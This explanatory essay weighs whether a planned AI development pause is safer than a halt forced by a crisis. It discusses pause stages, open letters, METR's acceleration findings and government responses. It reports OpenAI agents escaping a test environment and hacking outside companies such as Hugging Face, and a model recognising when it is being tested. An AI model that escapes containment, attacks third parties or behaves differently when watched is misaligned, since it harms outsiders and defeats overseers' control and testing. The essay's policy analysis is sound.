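# Whether a planned AI pause is safer than a halt forced by a crisis

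## What separates a planned pause from a crisis halt

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop or deliberate slowdown in building more capable AI systems. Proposals for a pause concern frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many people in those companies now accept that a slowdown may become necessary, but they disagree with one another and with outside critics about whether to plan it in advance or wait until an accident forces it. Others think a deliberate pause would do more harm than good.

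This dispute was largely hypothetical until 2026, when two developments made it practical. First, AI systems began to do a growing share of the research that produces their more capable successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites OpenAI's estimate that its AI agents put in about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. Second, OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Because an accident had prompted the pause, OpenAI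 had to decide under pressure what to stop and when to begin again.

### What a pause can stop

Developers make and use a frontier model in four broad stages. The first, pretraining, takes the most time and money. The model learns to predict text by training on a very large body of it, and acquires its general abilities in the process. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the developer gives the model tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, and rewards it for completing them. The developer then uses the model inside the company, where staff test it and where it may write code or run experiments for the next model. Finally, the developer releases the model to customers. These stages can overlap, since a company can sell one model while using a stronger one internally and pretraining a third.

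A pause can stop any one of these stages and leave the rest running. Anthropic told investors in a filing of October 26, 2026 that it had chosen to delay its next pretraining run by more than a month, but it released two new models on November 9, as *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out. Conversely, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls. Such a suspension cuts off customers, but it does not in itself prevent a developer from training a successor.

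The choice of stage matters because different dangers arise at different stages. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside a test, on an internal OpenAI model, so a ban on releases would not have stopped them. Nor would a ban on new pretraining, because the model already existed. The public might hardly notice a halt to building stronger models. Rodriguez notes that people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today, and that businesses could keep finding new uses for them.

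### Four kinds of halt

What triggers a halt is separate from how well anyone prepared for it, though discussions of pauses often conflate the two. An accident can trigger a halt that follows a detailed plan, and a company can stop work with neither a crisis nor a plan. Halts therefore fall into four cases, depending on whether a crisis triggered them and whether anyone had planned for them.

| | Rules ready before the halt | Rules improvised during or after it |
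|---|---|---|
| **No incident sets it off** | Planned pause. Example: Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one | Improvised pause. Example: Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run |
| **An incident sets it off** | Prepared emergency stop. Example: a stock exchange's circuit breaker, which suspends trading when prices fall by a preset amount | Crisis halt. Example: OpenAI's pause in model training after the Hugging Face breach |

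A planned pause is a stop or slowdown whose scope, trigger, checks and restart conditions are set before it begins. Anthropic's 14-day wait comes close, because its trigger, scope and length are fixed in advance. Under the rule, which the company announced in November 2026, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable until two weeks after it finishes training that model. It may use the model for safety and security work during that time. The pause is very small, however, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research.

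A crisis halt begins under pressure from an incident, and the people responsible work out its rules during the halt or afterwards. On the public evidence, OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 was a crisis halt. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it put new guardrails in place, which suggests that the company settled at least part of its restart condition after the halt began. This classification is provisional because OpenAI may have had internal procedures that outsiders have not seen.

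Like a crisis halt, a prepared emergency stop begins with an incident, but the people who carry it out follow rules written beforehand. The table uses the circuit breaker from finance as its example because no AI developer's halt in 2026 is as clear a case.

The remaining case, an improvised pause, receives the least attention. Anthropic's pretraining delay is an example. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress on security by January. The absence of a crisis gave Anthropic time to think, but nobody outside the company had seen the original start date, and outsiders have no stated test for judging whether the work is complete.

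A worrying test result does not count as an incident in the table. If a company has agreed beforehand to stop when a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability, and a test then shows that level, the stop is a planned pause, because a measurement triggered it before anything had gone wrong. A plan written in response to one accident and kept ready for the next also counts as preparation, and much of the planning of 2026 is of this kind. Preparation is a matter of degree, since a real halt may have a clear trigger but no restart condition, or a restart condition but no clear trigger.

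### What any halt must settle

Whoever calls a halt has to answer five questions, either beforehand or in the middle of events.

- Scope: which work stops, at which companies, and what may continue. Anthropic's pretraining delay, for example, left smaller-scale internal research running.
- Trigger: the event, date or measurement that starts the halt. A trigger can be a dangerous capability that appears in tests, an accident, or simply the completion of a new model.
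- Decision-maker: who has the authority to declare that the trigger has occurred, and to order the stop. This may be the company, a group of companies acting together, or a government.
- Verification: how the parties to a halt, and the public, can check that the others are keeping to it.
- Restart condition: what someone must show before the work resumes, and to whom. A fixed period is the simplest condition, but the end of a period is not evidence that anyone has solved the problem.

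How easily outsiders can verify a pause depends on what it limits. A limit on the computing power used in a training run is easier to verify than a limit on the research a company does with a finished model. A restart condition based on safety tests is only as reliable as those tests, and Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, a passing score is weak grounds for restarting.

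Leaving the questions open also has a political drawback. When a 2025 open letter called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that it didn't specify how to implement a moratorium. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, reported both the objection and a reply from the writer Scott Alexander and others, who argued that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details later. Their argument depends on there being time to work out the details before anyone needs them.

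### What "safer" means

One halt is safer than another if it leaves a lower total risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe here means harm too great for societies to readily recover from, such as a permanent loss of control over AI systems or a biological attack with mass casualties. The risk falls into three periods.

Development continues at full speed until a halt begins. Waiting for a crisis prolongs the risk from this development, and it relies on the crisis being a warning shot, which is a harmful but survivable incident that reveals a larger danger. The first serious accident might not be survivable, or no clear accident might occur, in which case the halt would never come.

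Some dangers remain during the halt. Existing models may still be in use, someone may try to steal them, and developers outside the halt can continue their work. Rodriguez describes how this last danger could grow. If OpenAI stops for a month today, its rivals gain about a month. If a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running around the clock, that rival might make several months' worth of progress in the same month.

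Much depends on how people used the time before the restart. Safety researchers may have found and fixed serious faults. New chips and research ideas may also have accumulated unused, a buildup usually called capability overhang, and developers could then use them all at once. A halt that ends in a sudden jump in capability could leave the world worse off than steady progress would have.

The three risks combine in a simple way. Let *b* be the probability of catastrophe before the halt, *d* the probability during it if none has occurred so far, and *a* the probability after the restart if none has occurred by then. The total risk is:

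1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)(1 − *a*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting for a crisis gives *b* = 4%, *d* = 1% and *a* = 3%, for a total of about 7.8%. Suppose also that an early planned pause halves *b* to 2% but, because of overhang, doubles *a* to 6%. The total rises to about 8.8%, so the planned pause is more dangerous even though it reduces the risk in the first period. If *a* were 4% instead, the total would be about 6.9% and the planned pause would be safer. Nobody can currently measure these quantities with any precision, so the formula is useful mainly as a check on arguments based on only one of the three periods. A fair comparison must also use the same end date for both policies, since a longer period gives more time for something to go wrong.

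Economic and social harm should be counted separately from the risk of catastrophe, because combining them would make it impossible to tell whether a halt that caused large losses was also dangerous. A halt may reduce companies' revenue, lose investors money and delay treatments for patients. A crisis may do the same on a larger scale, even when nothing irreversible happens. These losses can be good reasons to prefer one policy to another. The boundary between the two kinds of harm is not sharp. If a network of hijacked computers caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the harm would be economic if the victims could shut the network down, but closer to a catastrophe if they could not.

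### Public calls for a pause or slowdown, 2023 to 2026

The first widely known call for a pause was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 22, 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The institute's much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), set no length. It asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus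 that it would be "done safely and controllably".

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without necessarily stopping. On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for embedded evaluators (outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to an AI company), common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Dario Amodei said that pacing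 did not mean halting model training. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for legislation requiring companies to assess risks, submit their models to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The legislation would also limit how fast AI may take over the building of its own successors and pace the frontier as a whole. The proposed speed limit would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic adopted for itself.

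## The case for planning a slowdown before a crisis

The argument for preparing in advance has four premises:

1. AI capabilities may soon grow faster than people's ability to understand and control AI systems.
2. Companies and countries will not slow down alone, because their competitors would overtake them.
3. The tools for a joint slowdown do not exist yet and would take a long time to build.
4. An improvised halt in an emergency will therefore come too late or work badly.

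If the premises hold, governments and companies should build the tools now, even though nobody knows whether anyone will need them.

Most of this argument appears in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 28, 2026. The signers saw a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier. The letter's supporters add that an improvised halt would be worse than a planned one. One of them, thezvi, argues that without groundwork people will either fail to coordinate or have to do so through "much worse mechanisms".

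Planning for a slowdown can be worthwhile even if one is unlikely. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that failing to plan how to do it "would be negligent". The July letter asks for what Ball had found missing from the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reasoned that a coordinated change of pace would be hard and "needs prep", so it is "obviously good" to ensure the option exists. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and considered it prudent to build the trust and infrastructure for acting at short notice.

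All four premises are empirical, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The conclusion also depends on a value judgement. Building the tools takes money and political effort and carries some risk of misuse, and people can disagree about how much of this to accept as protection against an uncertain danger.

### Who signed the letter

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list of signers on the day of publication. It then held 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, and 62 came from Meta. The total kept rising, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave it as 1,324. On the evening of July 28, Andrew Trask compared the signatures from three companies with the number of employees each had on LinkedIn, in figures that thezvi quotes:

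| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough because the headcounts include staff in every kind of job, and the figure for Google appears to cover only DeepMind, although some signers work elsewhere in Google. Senior people signed at higher rates than the averages suggest. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the only notable absence.

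The signatures are good evidence that many people close to the work want preparation. They are weaker evidence that AI research will speed up as the signers fear, because the letter was worded broadly enough for people with quite different expectations to sign it.

### Whether capabilities could outrun control

The best public evidence on the speed of progress is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley that assesses AI models. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research.

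According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR unreleased models' scores on benchmarks (standard tests), measures of computing power, counts of code written and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. For its main measurement, METR compared how fast Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, rose before and after October 2025.

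The index rose 1.9 times as fast after that date as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate, which METR considered very uncertain, that the use of AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Causes other than AI use probably played a large part in late 2025, but METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not one of them. Human researchers still directed most of the work and used AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

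Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect in informal polls. Users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and faster individuals don't speed up the company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait several days for an experiment to finish.

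The estimate of a doubling could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that a computer can grade easily, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. But uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, includes METR's warning that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. METR found no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

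More seriously, outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret much of this material. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

Other evidence is mixed. The research organisation Epoch AI found that three of four public measures of capability had accelerated relative to a steady trend from 2023, apparently because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Not every acceleration, then, comes from AI doing research. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and some of his colleagues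 disagreed with him. Before METR's study, Benjamin Todd had concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Much of the new evidence comes from unreleased models, which he could not have seen.

Faster progress does not by itself mean a loss of control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's risk policy. METR also wrote that the company's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research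 group says*.

The evidence that capabilities are growing faster is fairly good for one company and one kind of task, but the evidence that people will lose control of the resulting systems is much weaker. The attack on Hugging Face shows that control can fail with present models, but the claim that it will fail catastrophically with later ones is a forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

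### Competition and the missing tools

The claim that competitors will not slow down alone is based on their incentives, which Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows falls behind if its rivals keep racing, and it gives up a chance to take the lead if they slow too. Each company therefore does better by competing, although all would prefer a joint agreement to restrain themselves.

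Anthropic's conduct in the autumn of 2026 fits this description. On September 12, in the middle of METR's study, Amodei called for slower progress while Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. Anthropic had finished training one unreleased model in July and completed two more between August and October.

OpenAI paused some training by itself after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic later delayed a pretraining run, so the premise is false if taken literally. These interruptions lasted weeks or were due to last weeks. The evidence supports the narrower claim that no leading company has yet slowed by itself for as long as supporters of pacing think necessary.

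The tools for a joint slowdown are almost certainly missing. Competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to restrict their work, and Geoff Penington, a signer at OpenAI, named antitrust as an obstacle. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support, and that it would be difficult to check whether authoritarian governments comply.

It is harder to know how long the tools would take to build, and the signers gave no estimate. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI thought the work was urgent because many experts considered an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, plausible within two years. The argument requires only that building the tools take longer than the warning an emergency would give. An emergency that unfolds over days or weeks would leave no time to pass a new law, let alone negotiate a treaty.

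The claim that improvised halts come late or work badly has the least direct support from AI, where there have been few halts of any kind. It also doesn't follow from the other premises, because a crisis can create new political support, and frightened governments sometimes act quickly. Preparation would still help them use that support well, provided the plan fitted the crisis that occurred.

### Build the means, slow down or stop

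People who accept these premises disagree about what AI companies should do in the meantime. Some want only to build the means of slowing down, while Amodei wants companies to slow now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research and advocacy organisation, wants the world to stop before anyone builds superintelligence. All three approaches would need some of the same tools, including verification, which a ban requires at least as much as a slowdown does.

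Asking only for the means to slow down made it possible to gather many signatures because, as thezvi explains, people could sign without agreeing that the danger was near or even what it was. Until the Hugging Face breach, he had opposed forcing all companies to slow down, because the available tools were poor and he thought it was too early, but he supported making an individual company pause if its models could not pass safety tests. Wolfe had a different concern about acting before institutions are ready. He wanted democratic processes to set the pace of AI, and argued that they cannot do so until companies disclose more about how they train their models and use them internally.

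Amodei signed the letter but went further in September, giving two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second was how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack. They acted as a collective, sacrificed themselves for the group and attacked targets unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

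He also argued that extra time had become more useful. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. Current models do show such behavior. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" if developers used it to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

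Amodei offered no figure for this reduction, and the benefit depends on how companies use the time. If he is right, building the means to slow down without slowing down would waste months in which researchers could learn a great deal from the models they already have. Sam Altman gave another use for the time when he told a podcast that AI developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden around some of these new capability levels", Axios reports.

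Soares thought the letter decent by the standards of 2024, but said it understated the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He approved of the sentence about capabilities outrunning control, but objected to what the signers wanted to buy time for. He said readers could take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, when the greater risk was that future systems would replace humanity. He considered security measures futile once recursive self-improvement was seriously under way, and asked how more oversight would solve the problem.

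The same criticism applies to Amodei's plan, which relies on outside evaluators and further safety work while development continues. In reply to Soares, thezvi agreed that the letter was softer than the situation warranted, but defended its vagueness as necessary to get so many people to sign. Support for a stop also extends well beyond MIRI. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* had over 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it.

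Amodei rejects a full stop as both infeasible and undesirable. In his September essay, he doubted how far democratic governments could coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also believed that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that refusing to build it would either deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

Much of this disagreement depends on how dangerous AI would be no matter who builds it. If the chance of destroying civilisation is above 90%, it hardly matters who builds the system first, and competition with authoritarian states is no reason to continue development. If the chance is closer to 2%, that competition matters much more, although 2% is still far above the risk of collapse anyone would accept for a bridge.

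Amodei and Soares also disagree about whether people can learn to control stronger systems by studying weaker ones, and current evidence cannot settle the question. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind, who signed the letter, pointed out that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. That gap is a reason to distrust reassuring results from current models, although another year or two of research might still narrow it.

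### Whether governments would use the brake too readily

Some critics fear that governments able to slow AI will do so too often or for the wrong reasons. thezvi complains that these critics warn of "international tyranny" whenever anyone proposes groundwork for cooperation. Some signers share a milder form of the worry. One of them, an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy, promised to fight any permanent pause and to keep the world out of a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates".

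Supporters can answer that the present incentives all favour speed. A government that slows its own companies gives foreign rivals an advantage, so it has a strong reason not to. Governments can also intervene without a carefully designed tool. Export controls took Anthropic models offline in 2026, and a frightened government may use whatever powers it has.

Events since the letter nevertheless give the critics some support. In July, Amodei signed the letter, which asked for the option to slow down, and less than seven weeks later he called for an actual slowdown. He had explained what worried him, but an opponent could reasonably conclude that people who ask for the option will soon want to use it. The letter also left open who would decide on a slowdown, on what evidence, and when it would end. A mechanism with a narrow trigger and a clear restart condition would be harder to abuse than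 a general power to slow AI, so how strong the objection is depends largely on details the signers had not yet proposed.

### Whether the companies have a commercial motive

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei was calling for slower progress. The offering could be the largest ever, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Critics dismiss such calls as a way to make money, and a company could profit from them in several ways. A warning that AI may soon build its own successors can also advertise the company to investors. New rules may burden small competitors more than large ones, and a limit on the rate of progress could protect the companies already in the lead. Amodei himself says one merit of coordinated pacing is that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".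 He also acknowledges accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests.

But investors also want a company to grow, and a binding slowdown could delay the products that bring in revenue. The charge is most plausible when a company can call for slower progress without giving anything up. In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, which involves some sacrifice, but not to slowing down alone. Its continued acceleration is what one would expect if the call were a sales pitch, but also if no company could slow down alone without losing too much, so METR's finding does not settle the question. Anthropic's later decision to delay a pretraining run counts somewhat in its favour.

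The signers' employers also have different commercial interests. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* said that the same labs had championed openness in AI only days before the letter, but Anthropic had not joined the statement in support of open models. Willison reports that it published a separate position, which stressed misuse and the danger of authoritarian governments building more powerful models. The companies thus disagreed about open models, a policy that greatly affects their competitors, while many of their employees supported the same letter on pacing.

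A company's motives matter a great deal when nobody outside can check its claims about AI, though they don't make those claims false. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's study by saying the information was commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but outsiders cannot tell how much each influenced a particular redaction.

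METR's independence helps only up to a point. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models. A public body with legal powers could do more. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi agrees, arguing that legislators should want to read METR's full report of about 100 pages.

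## The case for waiting until events call for a halt

People who would rather wait may accept that a halt could become necessary but doubt that anyone can usefully design one now. Some argue that legislators who write rules before they understand a danger will target the wrong thing. Others doubt that researchers can do much with extra time until there are dangerous systems to study. A more fatalistic argument is that governments rarely restrain a profitable industry until something visibly goes wrong, so a crisis will determine when any halt happens, whatever anyone plans. The months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face offer a partial test of this prediction.

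### Rules written too early

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British historian of science David Collingridge described the problem with early rules. To prevent a technology from doing harm, people must know about the harm while they can still change the technology, which is seldom the case. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, by the critic Evgeny Morozov, quotes Collingridge's summary, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that new technologies are still changing and that their effects become evident only with large-scale use. By then, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

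AI fits the early half of this description well. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares it with nuclear power, where regulators quantify a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor core. The worst fears about AI concern systems that do not exist yet, so there are no case studies or accident statistics. A premature rule could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress.

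The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which members of Congress introduced in September 2026, would apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Regulators can check this threshold fairly easily, but it measures danger only indirectly. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, a dangerous one could fall below it. The bill's sponsors seem to have expected this, since the bill would have a new secretary of AI adjust the threshold every year.

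Annual adjustment is close to what Collingridge recommended. He concluded that regulators should prefer decisions they can easily correct as they learn, not that they should wait. Karnofsky similarly thinks a mature understanding of AI risk could take decades, and that firm answers to some questions may have to wait until the dangerous systems exist. He therefore favours preliminary safety commitments that AI companies adopt early and revise often, as they do with their products. He wants policymakers to encourage this process rather than impose detailed regulations or wait for risk management to mature. However, a company that can revise its commitments can also loosen them when they become inconvenient.

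The dilemma is a good argument against detailed, permanent rules, but a poor argument for having no rules at all. It also rests on the assumption that late control is difficult but possible. If people could permanently lose control of an AI system, waiting for full knowledge would be much riskier than it was with cars or pesticides.

### Time bought too soon

Amodei, who now wants to slow down, made the best-known version of the argument about wasted time. He thought the 2023 pause proposal made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much.

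His objection, however, was about the models and did not depend on whether a crisis had occurred. It supports waiting until models are worth studying, and he believes they already are. Someone who wants to wait for an accident must also claim that today's models are still too unlike the dangerous ones to teach researchers much.

A pause could also serve purposes other than safety research. Amodei mentions public deliberation about how society should use AI. Phil Aroneanu directs Irreplaceable, a group that campaigns for a halt to all frontier development. He believes a pause would give Congress time to write good laws, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Legislators could have used that time in 2023, just as they could now. Still, each pause is likely to be expensive and use up goodwill, and one that achieved little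 could make the next harder to obtain.

### Who resists slowing down now

President Trump objects on the grounds of competition with China. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* quotes him as saying that the United States leads China in AI, that he wants to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". In November he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (Trump prefers to call AI "SI", for "super intelligence".) He also called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need watching. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

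The Chinese government distrusts the motives behind American calls for restraint. After Amodei wrote in his September essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, Beijing dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reports. The state-run Global Times was harsher, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, as quoted in Alberto's newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. Even so, Xi Jinping told Trump in November that the two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

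If both governments refuse to slow down because they are rivals and distrust each other, companies and researchers cannot bring about a joint halt by planning ahead. It is then plausible that only a shock could change the governments' minds, though neither has proposed waiting for a disaster.

### Whether incidents create political will

Writers on AI safety often expect a shock to make a pause politically possible. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that pauses and mandatory oversight may become discussable "only after a concrete incident reframes the risk". *Bridging the Gap* (2021) found that high-profile incidents had driven earlier, smaller changes in AI policy, including the pushback against discriminatory algorithms in British visa decisions.

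Political scientists, notably Thomas Birkland, call a sudden, harmful event of this kind a focusing event, because it draws attention to a neglected problem. Attention alone does not produce a law. In John Kingdon's theory, major change becomes possible when three things coincide: a problem nobody can deny, a workable solution experts have already developed, and favourable politics. This opens a policy window, which usually closes quickly, so someone must be ready to push a proposal through while it is open.

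The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, uses Kingdon's theory to examine when disasters have led to international agreements. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led to large reforms in the United States but no treaty, since little radiation escaped and other countries saw it as an American problem. After the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

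The newsletter attributes the speed of agreement after Chernobyl largely to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already existed and had the Soviet Union as a member. It derives five conditions that make an agreement more likely from this and other cases. The table applies them to the Hugging Face attack.

| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | Hugging Face attack, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A capable international body | The IAEA, with nuclear experts and treaty drafters | No comparable body for AI |
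| A clear cause | One reactor, which Moscow acknowledged under pressure | OpenAI's agents, as the company disclosed |
| Harm across borders | Fallout over much of Europe | Little damage, mainly to companies |
| Aligned politics | International pressure and a more open Soviet leadership | Rivalry between the United States and China |
| A solution ready for use | IAEA staff could quickly draft rules on warning and assistance | Competing proposals without agreement |

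By this comparison, only one of the five conditions, a clear cause, is plainly present, so nobody should have expected a treaty to follow. The conditions are a plausible reading of history rather than a tested law, because the newsletter draws them from a handful of well-documented cases whose outcomes were already known. It also mentions that governments negotiated the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty before any major disaster, so the claim that only a crisis can produce restraint is too strong, although neither treaty required governments to restrain an industry as valuable as AI.

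### What governments did after the Hugging Face attack

The American response was slow and mostly voluntary. In mid-September, almost two months after OpenAI's disclosure, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

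Later that month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. The Associated Press reports that the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The accord allows for later regulation but does not commit anyone to a halt.

The United States and China agreed in the same period to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements, which differ little except in Trump's use of "SI". The channel could be useful if, for example, AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure and the second country's government had to decide whether this was a deliberate attack. But The Straits Times'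 *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

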